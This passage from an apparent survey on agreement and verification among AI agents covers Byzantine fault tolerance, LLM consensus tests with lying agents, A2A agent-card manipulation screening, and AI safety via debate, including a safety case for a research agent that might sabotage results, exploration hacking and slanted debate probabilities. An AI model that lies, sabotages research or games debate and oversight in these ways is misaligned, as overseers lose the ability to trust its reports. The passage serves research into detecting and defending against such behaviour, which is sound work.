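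Suppose instead that the commander is the traitor and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 honestly reports its order, so Lieutenant 1 hears the same things as before and must attack again. Lieutenant 2 has heard "retreat" from the commander and "the commander said attack" from Lieutenant 1. It would hear the same things if the commander were loyal and Lieutenant 1 were lying, so it must obey the order to retreat. The two loyal lieutenants therefore act differently. More rounds of discussion would not help, because a traitor can keep its story consistent.

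More generally, a group with m traitors needs at least 3m + 1 members to reach agreement. Suppose, for example, that some method let nine generals cope with three traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing three of the nine parts. A single traitor would control only three parts, which the method can handle, so the three generals would reach agreement. But three generals cannot reach agreement when one is a traitor, so no such method exists. Lamport and colleagues show that the limit stays the same even if the lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of each other.

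### What a fourth general or a signature changes

Four generals, a commander and three lieutenants, can reach agreement even if one of them is a traitor. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order it received, then follows the majority of the three versions it has, or retreats if there is no majority. If a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant still has at least two true copies of the order, so the majority is correct. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants pass on their orders honestly, so they have the same three versions and make the same decision.

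When there are more traitors, lieutenants must also report what other lieutenants said their orders were, so the method needs m + 1 rounds of messages to handle m traitors. With ten generals and three traitors, the fourth round alone takes 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 messages, unless the generals combine some of them.

Signatures remove the need for a fourth general. If nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed order without others noticing, a traitorous lieutenant cannot invent an order from a loyal commander. If a traitorous commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other, the lieutenants can exchange the signed orders. Both then see that the commander signed conflicting orders, and both follow the same default rule, such as retreating. With signatures, loyal generals can reach agreement no matter how many traitors there are.

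A signature proves who made a statement, but not that it is true. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor may give meaningless readings, and that their methods guarantee only that every computer uses the same reading. They recommend installing several separate sensors for important measurements, but a group cannot add witnesses to an event that only a liar saw.

The generals can also choose a plan together. Each one sends its opinion to the others by one of these methods, so that all loyal generals have the same list of opinions, and they follow the majority. Lamport and colleagues argue that a few traitors can change the result only if the loyal generals were almost evenly divided, in which case neither choice could be called bad. That is reasonable for matters of judgment, but a question of fact can have a wrong answer even when honest agents are divided. If a forklift's battery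 is failing, and four honest agents think so while three think it is sound, two liars can make "sound" win by five votes to four.

### Dropping the highest and lowest numbers

When agents report numbers, a listener can limit the effect of lies without working out who lied. Suppose seven agents estimate how many forklifts need servicing. The five honest agents report 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, and two liars each report 100. The honest average is 12, but the average of all seven reports is about 37. If the listener drops the two highest and two lowest reports, the remaining three, 12, 13 and 14, average 13.

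This works for any number of liars, as long as the listener knows an upper limit, B, on how many there are. The listener drops the B highest and B lowest reports, and every remaining number falls between the lowest and highest honest reports. To see why, suppose a remaining number were above every honest report. It must have come from a liar. The B reports dropped from the top were at least as high, so they must have come from liars too. That makes B + 1 liars, more than the limit. The same argument applies at the bottom.

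One listener needs at least 2B + 1 reports, or nothing will be left to average. A group needs at least 3B + 1 members if they must settle on nearly the same number and liars can send different numbers to different members.

In the example, the liars can move the trimmed average only between 11 and 13, whatever they report. The protection is much weaker when honest agents disagree widely. If the honest agents report 10, 20, 50, 80 and 90, their average is 50, but two liars reporting 100 raise the plain average to 64 and the trimmed average to 73. Trimming does worse here because it discards the two lowest honest reports. The trimmed average still falls within the range of honest reports, as guaranteed, but a range of 10 to 90 is too wide for the guarantee to help much.

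Trimming also depends on setting the right limit on the number of liars. If a third liar joins the original example and the listener still drops only two reports from each end, one liar's report of 100 remains and the average rises to 35. If the honest agents all rely on the same faulty maintenance log, trimming does not remove their error.

### Why the guarantee does not cover arguments

A listener can find the highest and lowest of a set of numbers, but arguments have no such order. A false argument may also sound more moderate than a true one. A listener could score each argument and drop the lowest, but the result would then depend on how well the listener can judge arguments.

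Trimming also can't correct honest reports that are wrong, and liars that can argue may change what honest agents believe before they report. If two liars persuade the five honest agents to raise their estimates from 10–14 to 40–44, the trimmed average will fall between 40 and 44. The listener will be badly misled even though the average is within the range of the honest reports, which is all that trimming guarantees.

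The theorems also assume that honest members follow a fixed procedure, but telling a language model to seek agreement doesn't specify how it should respond to each message, and its responses can vary from run to run.

### Language models that struggled to agree on a number

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether language models could agree on a whole number between 0 and 50 when none of them had a preferred number. Each honest agent started with a random number. In every round, all agents announced a number with a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. A run ended when about two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if the honest agents all held the same number and one of them had started with it.

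With no liars present, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models tested, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of 16 did worse than groups of four (33.3% against 46.6%). Qwen3-14B also did worse when the instructions mentioned that malicious agents might be present, succeeding in 59.1% of runs, compared with 75.4% when they did not.

The task was easy. All the agents saw the same numbers, so they could have agreed in one round by all adopting the lowest. These are small models, and stronger ones might have thought of such a rule. The result shows that telling models to agree does not make them follow a procedure that guarantees agreement.

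Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four liars to groups of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. The groups succeeded less often, mostly because they ran out of time, and they seldom stopped with a wrong result. This doesn't show that liars would find it hard to steer a group, because these liars were told to prevent agreement and weren't told to promote a particular number. The voting rule also made blocking easier because liars counted towards the total. With four liars, a group could stop without their votes only if all eight honest agents voted to stop.

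The researchers ran each setting only 25 times, so small differences between settings mean little. Even a setting with no successes in 25 runs could have a true success rate of up to about 13%. The liars also had to send everyone the same message, so they could not split the group by telling different agents different things, as happens with the three generals.

### Adding a trimming rule

Ordinary software can supply some of the missing procedure. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) gave a similar task to 15 honest copies of a small Llama model and a varying number of liars. When a program removed the highest and lowest numbers before the agents saw them, agreement rose to about 100%. In one set of ten-run tests with two liars, it rose from 10% to 100%.

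Blocking lies probably explains only part of this improvement. In another test, the program always removed six numbers from each end, and agreement rose from 60% to 100% even with no liars. Trimming leaves a narrower set of numbers, which makes it easier for the agents to settle on one. Here the agents only had to agree, and the number did not have to be sensible.

The liars were also easy to filter out, because they were told to push the numbers towards the extremes and did not know about the filter. Anand and Pappas note that liars could evade it by reporting numbers inside the honest agents' range, and leave agreement on plans and answers to future work.

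### Filtering answers by quality

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, adapted trimming to questions with a correct answer. Each agent first answers alone and scores its answer from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be correct. It then exchanges answers with its neighbors, the agents it can communicate with, and scores theirs the same way. It drops up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only ones that score below its own, and uses the rest to revise its answer. F is the largest number of unreliable neighbors any agent might have, including honest agents that make mistakes.

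Dropping messages could split the group into parts that no longer hear from each other, so the network needs enough links. For any two non-overlapping sets of agents, at least one set must contain an agent with F + 1 or more neighbors outside that set. Each agent then has at least one answer left after filtering, and information from at least one agent can still reach all the others. Every answer a reliable agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from another reliable agent. Because this guarantee is about scores, it helps only if the agents can tell good answers from bad ones.

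The researchers compared this rule with an earlier one that gives more weight to agents that say they are confident. Most groups had four agents using a stronger model, two using a weaker one, and one liar that always claimed full confidence. The HMMT groups had four strong agents and three liars. The table shows how often the strong agents were right before and after six rounds of discussion in which every agent could communicate with every other.

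| Test | Stronger model | Trusting stated confidence | Scoring the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | GPT-4o mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| Commonsense, 30 questions | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

An agent can claim any level of confidence, so a rule that trusts these claims lets a liar choose how much influence it has. Scoring the answers avoided this collapse. But in four of the five tests, the strong agents were slightly less accurate after the discussion than before it, so scoring mainly limited the harm from talking to liars. The weaker agents did benefit, and their accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 55%. The discussion also requires 91 model calls per question for seven agents, compared with seven if they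 all answer alone.

In the HMMT test, three of the seven agents were liars, more than the Byzantine generals theorem allows. This does not contradict the theorem, which applies to groups that must reach agreement whatever the liars do. The filtering rule does not guarantee such agreement, and a strong model could check the answers to the mathematics problems itself.

Lee and colleagues tested only groups of seven or nine agents and one kind of liar, which repeated a weak model's answers, overstated its confidence and did not adapt its arguments to its listeners. They also warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and discard them. Skilled persuaders are likely to be harder to filter out. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, found that a group member trained to persuade made groups less accurate and less likely to agree, even when the groups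 used existing defenses against Byzantine agents.

### A standard that required sincerity

Designers could require honesty in the language that agents use to communicate, instead of filtering messages. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, tried this with a standard that gave each type of message a formal meaning. Under FIPA (2002), an agent may send an "inform" message only if it believes the statement, wants the listener to believe it, and does not think the listener already knows whether it is true. The standard treats agreeing to a request as informing the other agent that one intends to carry it out, so agreeing insincerely would also break the rule.

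The rule forbids lies but allows omissions and misleading truths, such as the forklift seller's remark about the mechanic. It also provides no way to catch a lie. A listener that receives an inform message is entitled to conclude that the speaker believes the statement, but whether the listener should believe it too depends on how far it trusts the speaker. From the late 1990s, critics objected that no outsider could verify what an agent believed. Many programs contain nothing that clearly corresponds to a belief, so even reading the code might not show what they believe. The probes that researchers now train on language models could provide some evidence, but only to whoever runs the model. Critics also pointed out that the rule assumed sincerity in negotiations, where agents have good reason to lie.

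Some critics proposed defining a message by the public commitment it creates instead. A bidder at an auction is bound by their bid, whatever they privately intended. Similarly, a seller's agent that said a battery was in good condition could be held to that claim. Others could check the claim without knowing what the agent believed, but only if they learned the battery's true condition.

### What current standards check

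Current standards cover how to check an agent's identity but set no rules about its beliefs. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents from different companies find each other and exchange tasks. According to *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis, Google introduced A2A in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, agents can work together without sharing their internal thoughts or plans, whereas FIPA made the sender's beliefs part of a message's meaning.

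Each A2A agent publishes an agent card, a file that describes its identity, its skills and how other agents should connect to it. The company that runs the agent writes the card and can sign it, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an unsigned card still meets the standard. A valid signature shows who issued the card and that nobody has altered it since. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) explains that a signature does not show that the card's claims are true. A buyer's agent could confirm that a card came from the forklift seller and still have no evidence for the card's claim that the seller tests every battery.

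Proof of identity also does not show what an agent is allowed to do. A2A leaves permissions to each system that uses it, according to *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026). *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that an agent receiving a request can confirm who sent it, but not whether the sender has the legal authority to make it. An agent might prove that it belongs to a company and then order ten forklifts that nobody at the company approved.

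A2A also offers weaker protection than the signed orders that helped the generals, because its optional signature covers an agent's card rather than its messages. Agents prove their identity for each connection, so when one agent passes on another's message, the recipient can verify who forwarded it but not who wrote it. If a sender gave two agents conflicting instructions, they would need individually signed messages to prove to each other what the sender had told them.

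Some misleading cards can be detected from their wording. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues searched 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 public cards, then inserted manipulations into real cards to test a screening system. The manipulations included hidden instructions to the reader, unsupported performance figures and skills that did not fit the agent's stated purpose. With the best language model as judge, the system caught 97.0% of them and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cards. On a separate set of invented cards, detection ranged from 25.8% to 92.3% across nine models. Such a system can flag a weather assistant that offers to transfer cryptocurrency. It has much less evidence to use when a forklift seller falsely claims to test every battery, because nothing in the card contradicts the claim.

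## Debate before a judge: what the protocols guarantee

A rival of the forklift seller would have a reason to check whether the seller really tests every battery and to tell the buyer. Debate, a method for training and checking AI systems, adds such a rival to every conversation.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for two equally able AI systems and a weaker judge, usually a person. Both systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the system that said the most true and useful things. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. The game is mainly for training. If honest answers win, a system trained to win should learn to give them, and it can later answer questions without a debate.

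"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears a full comparison of the two places, but if both debaters choose their best arguments, this single line of argument is good evidence of what a full comparison would show.

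### A false total for 1,024 invoices

Suppose a company has 1,024 repair invoices that add up to $480,000. One debater, the claimant, says the total is $500,000. The other, the challenger, disagrees, and the judge has no time to add up the invoices.

The claimant must state one total for the first 512 invoices and another for the last 512. The judge checks that the two figures add up to $500,000. If they do, at least one of them is false, because the true figures add up to $480,000. The challenger picks a half with a false figure, and the claimant must split that half in the same way.

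The disputed part shrinks from 1,024 invoices to 512, then 256, and after ten steps to one. The claimant has now stated a false amount for a single invoice. The judge only has to do ten additions and read that invoice, instead of reading all 1,024. The claimant can choose where to put the extra $20,000 but cannot get rid of it. An honest claimant is safe because every figure it gives is true, so the last invoice will match its figure whichever halves the challenger picks.

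Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below an enormous limit. They also prove that, with perfect play, debate lets a judge who can do only quick calculations settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. If the same judge hears from one system, it can settle only questions whose answers come with a proof that is quick to check, which most computer scientists believe is a much smaller class.

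### What the example assumes

The method works for invoices because a total divides into parts that the judge can check. Many expert judgments do not divide so neatly.

The challenger also has to identify which half is false. If it chose at random, and the claimant put the whole error in one half each time, the challenger would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false invoice.

Finally, the judge must get the last step right, since a mistake there reverses the verdict. Judging most invoices correctly is not enough, because the claimant can put the false figure on the invoice that is hardest to read. The judge must also be able to see the invoice. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden. Debate would therefore not have exposed the liar in the turnip story, where nobody could look in the pantry.

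Irving and colleagues base their hopes on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. They say experiments must determine whether this holds in a given setting, and researchers have since run experiments with people and models. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt two other assumptions, that the debaters are equally able and that one of them is truthful. If neither debater gains by telling the truth, the judge may have to choose between two false answers.

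### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes debates between people, many of them about physics. Dishonest debaters used several tactics to mislead, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. One tactic was to say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. Under the new rules for AI debaters, a copy of the debater is saved when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which point is now in dispute, so it can't tell which meaning would be convenient. Another tactic was paltering, or misleading with true statements. To counter it, the researchers let the honest debater challenge whether the claims, taken together, supported the answer.

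They found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments that reach a false conclusion because one or a few steps are wrong, and neither debater can tell which.

Suppose the claimant says that a number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. The claimant splits the possible divisors into two ranges and says that neither contains a divisor of the number. The challenger can run a fast test showing that the number isn't prime, so one of the two claims must be false. But to know which, the challenger would have to find a divisor, and there is no known fast way to do that. The claimant doesn't know which claim is false either, but can still make the argument.

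Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to reject this trick, because the honest argument looks so different. They are more worried about the physics debates, where they could build such arguments for every question they studied. At each step, the dishonest debater picks a relevant claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. After many steps, it either is defending something true or has collected enough false premises to support its answer.

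A judge can be unable to tell a sound argument from an obfuscated one, whose error is hard to find. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is false, a judge who checks ten steps at random will miss the error 99% of the time. A sound argument always passes the same check. In both cases, one debater says an error is unlikely and the other says there is probably one somewhere. Siding with the doubter means rejecting long sound arguments, while siding with the other debater means accepting obfuscated ones. Random checks work well only when an argument must contain many errors before its conclusion fails.

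### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid the problem by making the claimant perform the task and record every step in enough detail for a person to check. The challenger points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The method is "doubly efficient" because an honest debater needs little more computing than the task takes, and the judge needs far less. Because an honest debater can check every step itself, it can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

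The debaters and the judge can also cross-examine a debater by questioning a copy of it that has not seen the earlier messages. The copy can't adjust its answer to what has already been said, so a debater that is making things up risks contradicting itself.

Many steps depend on human judgment, and people disagree. The protocol therefore handles each such step as a matter of probability:

1. The claimant states the probability that a person would answer yes.
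2. Each debater asks a fresh copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so neither debater controls the result.
3. If the result is no higher than the claimant's probability, the step counts as a yes. Otherwise it counts as a no.
4. The challenger can stop the debate at any step and dispute the probability.

The judge samples human judgment only if the challenger stops the debate. If the challenger never does, the judge accepts the final result. Suppose the claimant is reviewing research on caffeine and learning and leaves out a study, saying that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the challenger stops the debate there, human raters look at the study. The claimant wins if the share who find the flaw is close to 75%, and loses otherwise.

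Under this protocol, the side that is right wins at least 60% of the time, and taking the majority verdict over repeated debates raises that rate. The guarantee requires that small errors in the probabilities have a limited effect on the result. If every probability changes by at most ε, the chance of a final yes must change by less than K × ε, for some number K. The number of samples grows with K² but does not depend on how long the task is. When the result is sensitive to every step, K can be as large as the number of steps, and the debate then does not reduce the judge's work.

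The number of samples the judge takes stays constant, but it can be very large. With K = 1, the protocol as written has the judge take about 20 million samples to check the claimant's figure to within about 0.2 percentage points. A practical version would have to use far fewer samples and accept a less precise check.

The protocol also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately, and that the full argument is short enough to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that a computation may be short for an AI system but far too long to write out in a form that people can check. For such tasks, the debaters have to go back to splitting claims and exploring only some parts.

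### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how many bits, or single yes-or-no symbols, the judge must read. They treat the task as a circuit of simple gates, each of which combines two bits into one. The claimant writes down the output of every gate, and the challenger names a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads the gate's number, its claimed output and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, this takes at most

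log₂(s) + 3 bits

For a circuit of about a million gates that is 23 bits, and doubling the circuit's size adds only one more. The judge cannot do much better, because if the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that for any problem debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n.

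The result assumes all-powerful debaters, which could find any flaw, so it does not cover obfuscated arguments. The claimant still has to write a million values. The theory also counts every bit equally, though a person may need days to decide whether one clause of a contract is fair.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting claims but gives the second debater an easier job. One debater, the prover, divides its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a part to divide further and says whether the estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.

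In the next round, the estimator's figures for the smaller parts imply a new probability for the part the prover picked. The prover gains the difference between the new probability and the old one if the change is in the direction it predicted, and loses the difference if the change is in the other direction. In the last round, human judgment replaces the estimator's new figure.

Suppose a claim needs ten parts to be true, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator can consistently rate the claim false and each part 90% likely to be true. If the prover picks a part, disputes its 90% as too low and goes straight to human judgment, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average it gains nothing. It also misses the starting reward for agreeing with the estimator's first verdict on the whole claim, because the estimator rated the claim false.

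Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any prover, there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover cannot, on average, tell from the truth. The estimator needs more computation than the prover. Their bound on the extra computation grows at least eightfold with each part added to a split, so each split can have only a few parts.

An honest prover is sure to do well only if it can answer every question its argument raises and the argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing, where ρ is small. Without stability, a dishonest estimator could defeat a sound argument by casting a little doubt on every part.

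An argument that needs all ten of its parts has a ρ of 10, since a 1% chance of error in each part can add up to a 10% chance that the conclusion fails. Suppose instead that 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works, and the argument concludes that most studies do. About 50 of the 200 would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion. Spread evenly, that is a 25% chance of error in each of the 200, so ρ is 4.

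Stability strongly affects how many debates training requires. With five rounds of splitting, trainers need on the order of 4⁵, or about 1,000, debates to get a useful signal when ρ is 4, and on the order of 100,000 when ρ is 10.

A prover with only an unstable argument will tend to lose even when it is right. The protocol rejects such arguments because it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones. This is a problem for mathematical proofs, since one bad step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having software check the proofs and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

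The guarantee also holds only on average. A prover earns most by answering correctly across many questions, but verdicts on individual questions can still be wrong. The July 2026 version of the paper repairs the proof by correcting an error in how the main theorem defined stability. Three researchers, now among its authors, found and fixed the error.

When an argument can tolerate errors, the judge may not need a second debater. Chen and colleagues consider tasks whose result stays the same even if a small share of the human answers are wrong. For these tasks, a judge can question a single system and spot-check its use of those answers. One version assumes that a cheating system has limited computing power. In that version, the number of checks is inversely proportional to the share of wrong answers the task can tolerate, so a task that tolerates 1% needs on the order of 100 checks, however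 long it is. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that no method with a single system works for every task. If the result depends on every human answer being right, the judge has to check them all.

### What else the judge learns

These guarantees concern only whether the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, September 2026) shows that a debater can win honestly and still influence what else the judge learns. For example, if the question is whether a bridge is unsafe, a debater can prove that it is by choosing evidence that also suggests the damage came from neglected maintenance, even though nobody asked about the cause.

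They measure how much information the debate transmits about the hidden matter, in bits. If neglect is initially 50% likely to be the cause, the judge has one bit of uncertainty. If the debate always left the judge 90% sure of the cause, 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain, so the debate would have conveyed 0.53 bits.

Holland and colleagues apply the measure to doubly-efficient debate, where the claimant states a probability at every step. The claimant first estimates each probability honestly. It then adds a small amount Δ if the hidden fact is true and subtracts Δ if it is false. The protocol has to tolerate small errors, because honest estimates vary too. If Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is 150 times K, the slant changes the claimant's chance of winning by at most about 1.3 percentage points. Yet the information conveyed grows at least in proportion to

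Δ² × number of rounds

until little uncertainty is left. Ten times as many rounds convey ten times as much, and doubling the slant conveys four times as much. The proof assumes that no step is nearly certain to go one way.

With K = 1, the permitted slant is only about 0.04 percentage points, so the claimant would need roughly six million rounds to reveal most of a hidden fact. But a practical debate would have to tolerate larger errors, because nobody will take 20 million samples to settle a dispute. With a slant of 5 percentage points, a few hundred rounds might be enough.

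As in other settings, the amount of information transmitted is a poor guide to who was misled. A debater that always hints at neglected maintenance, whatever the real cause, transmits zero bits because its hints don't depend on the truth, but a credulous judge would still believe that maintenance was neglected. Holland and colleagues mention an alternative that measures how close the judge's belief comes to the one the debater wants, which would fit deception better.

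A partial remedy lets the challenger object to a pattern as well as to a single step. The challenger can claim that the claimant's probabilities over the last W rounds were, on average, too high or too low, and the judge then compares those probabilities with human judgments. Averaging over many rounds tends to cancel random errors but not a constant slant. The check catches slants of 1/(d√W) or more. A claimant with such a slant wins at most 1 debate in 150, while one that is right and adds no slant still wins at least 60% of debates.

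By this formula, W must reach 256 rounds before the check covers even the largest slants that the original rules permitted, and smaller slants need longer stretches. The judge must examine every round in the stretch, so checking the entire debate would undo most of the saving in work that debate was meant to provide. The check also detects only errors that lean consistently in one direction. If a claimant slanted its figures up in odd rounds and down in even ones, its average error would be near zero, but anyone who knew the pattern could still read the message.

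### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data center for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, then the company resets the data center. The company trains the agent through prover–estimator debate and keeps training it while it is in use. The company accepts a paper only if it survives several debates.

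The argument has four main claims, each with important gaps.

| Claim | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to debate about as well as it can | Evidence that the agent isn't avoiding good strategies, and that ordinary training can find them |
| An agent that debates this well is mostly correct | Evidence that the arguments are stable and that judges make few systematic errors |
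| The agent stays mostly correct in use | Evidence that continued training keeps up with changes in its behavior |
| A small share of errors cannot cause unacceptable harm | A reliable estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take |

The first gap is exploration hacking. A model might never try certain winning arguments, such as a criticism it would rather people didn't learn to make, so training would never reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap and say nobody yet knows how to rule it out.

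Even a cooperative model might not learn the honest strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good estimator exists by describing a training procedure that requires the correct answers, so nobody can run it on the questions debate is meant for. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried ordinary training on reading-comprehension questions. Their debaters learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou argue that the failure was not just due to scale, but they started from a model with only about a billion parameters, and before training its estimator sometimes failed to output a valid probability. The result shows that the honest strategy does not emerge automatically, but it is weak evidence about larger models.

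The second claim depends on arguments about AI research being stable, and Buhl and colleagues offer no evidence that they are. It also depends on the judges. Their random mistakes should average out over training, but the agent could learn to exploit mistakes they make consistently. The agent could also equivocate, using a term in one sense in one part of its argument and in another sense elsewhere. Prover–estimator debate has no cross-examination to expose this, and a judge who sees only the last part of the argument would not notice.

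For the last claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as possible, much as in the theory of Byzantine agents. If the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and 1% of them are bad, the company should expect about ten bad actions per run. That is acceptable if sabotage requires a hundred, but not if one false table in a paper is enough. Statements that are true but subtly misleading are even harder to count, since a debate about whether the paper contains false claims might miss them.

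*Clear, Compelling Arguments (2026)* criticizes alignment safety cases more generally for departing from practice in other safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, while AI researchers have mostly used it to justify deploying a system that already exists. Buhl and colleagues plan for continued training during use, but their argument starts from a finished design. They conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". It also covers only uses where a few mistakes do little damage, because continued training would correct the agent too late if a single action could be catastrophic.

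## Debate before a judge: what trials with people and models found

The guarantees for debate assume that the judge makes few systematic errors. To test how real judges perform, researchers compare three arrangements. In the first, the judge answers a question alone. In the second, called consultancy, a single speaker argues for an assigned answer, which is true half the time. In the third, two debaters argue for opposing answers. On a question with two possible answers, a judge who always accepts the consultant's answer does no better than guessing. Because consultancy can leave judges less accurate than they would be alone, debate has to produce more accurate judgments than both consultancy and the judge working alone.

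Most trials from 2022 to 2024 used reading comprehension questions. The debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and could show the judge verified quotes from it, but the judge had not read it (*Empirical Progress on Debate*). Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer. Michael and colleagues (2023), using skilled human debaters, and Khan and colleagues (2024), using language models, found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many errors in the human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that training models to win debates against copies of themselves made judges more accurate. But debate's advantage shrank when the judge could read the story too, and a 2024 trial led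 by Zachary Kenton found that without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat the judge alone. Some of the early gains probably came from debaters quoting passages the judge could not otherwise see.

### People who begin with the wrong belief

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose claims that about half the judges initially got wrong. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten developments in science and technology. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then gave up. For this pair, each judge first said whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, then picked one of the two statements. After reading a debate or questioning a consultant, the judge picked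 again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant, and each speaker had three turns of up to 100 words.

The five experiments had 507 participants, but only 92 were in the main debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, as 19 people switched to the true statement and four switched away from it. With a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, as 16 people switched to the true statement and 18 switched away. Average confidence still rose more after hearing a consultant, from 57 to 73 out of 100, than after a debate, from 58 to 68.

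The best evidence that debate helped comes from the 23 people who changed their answers after one. Only four of them abandoned a true statement, while we would expect nine or ten to have done so if they had switched regardless of the truth. The final accuracy of 57.6% is weaker evidence, because 92 people could plausibly have scored that well by guessing. The final gap between the two groups could also be due to chance, and the debate group had more room to improve because it started ten points lower.

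The rules also limited what a dishonest debater could say. Carro and colleagues made each debater stick to a broad position so that the two sides would not drift into agreement. The debater defending the false statement about American policy had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, so its opponent could rebut this by mentioning Concorde. A debater free to tell a narrower lie would be harder to refute.

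### Panels and weighted votes

Carro and colleagues also formed 72 panels of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate, and combined their answers afterwards. The majority was right in 43.1% of panels before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The 65.3% was the highest accuracy of any arrangement with human judges, but the weighted vote was right in only two more panels than the simple majority (47 against 45).

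A majority vote magnifies whatever tendency the judges already have. If each of three judges is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

About 61% of the people who read debates were right, and at that rate the formula gives a majority of three judges a 66% chance of being right. Among people in the main debate group who began with the false broad belief, only 44% were right after the debate. At that rate, a majority of three would be right 41% of the time, less often than a single judge. The real panels roughly followed this pattern. Simple majorities were right in 42% of the panels where most members had begun with the false broad belief, and in 83% of the others.

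Letting judges talk to each other did not detectably improve their accuracy. In groups that discussed the case after the debate, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Before any discussion, confidence was a useful guide to accuracy. Among people who were at least 75% confident after a debate, 74% were right, so weighting votes by confidence might help.

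### Model judges

Carro and colleagues also showed the debates to eight language models. The table gives each model's accuracy without instructions on what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 63% |
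| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 59% |
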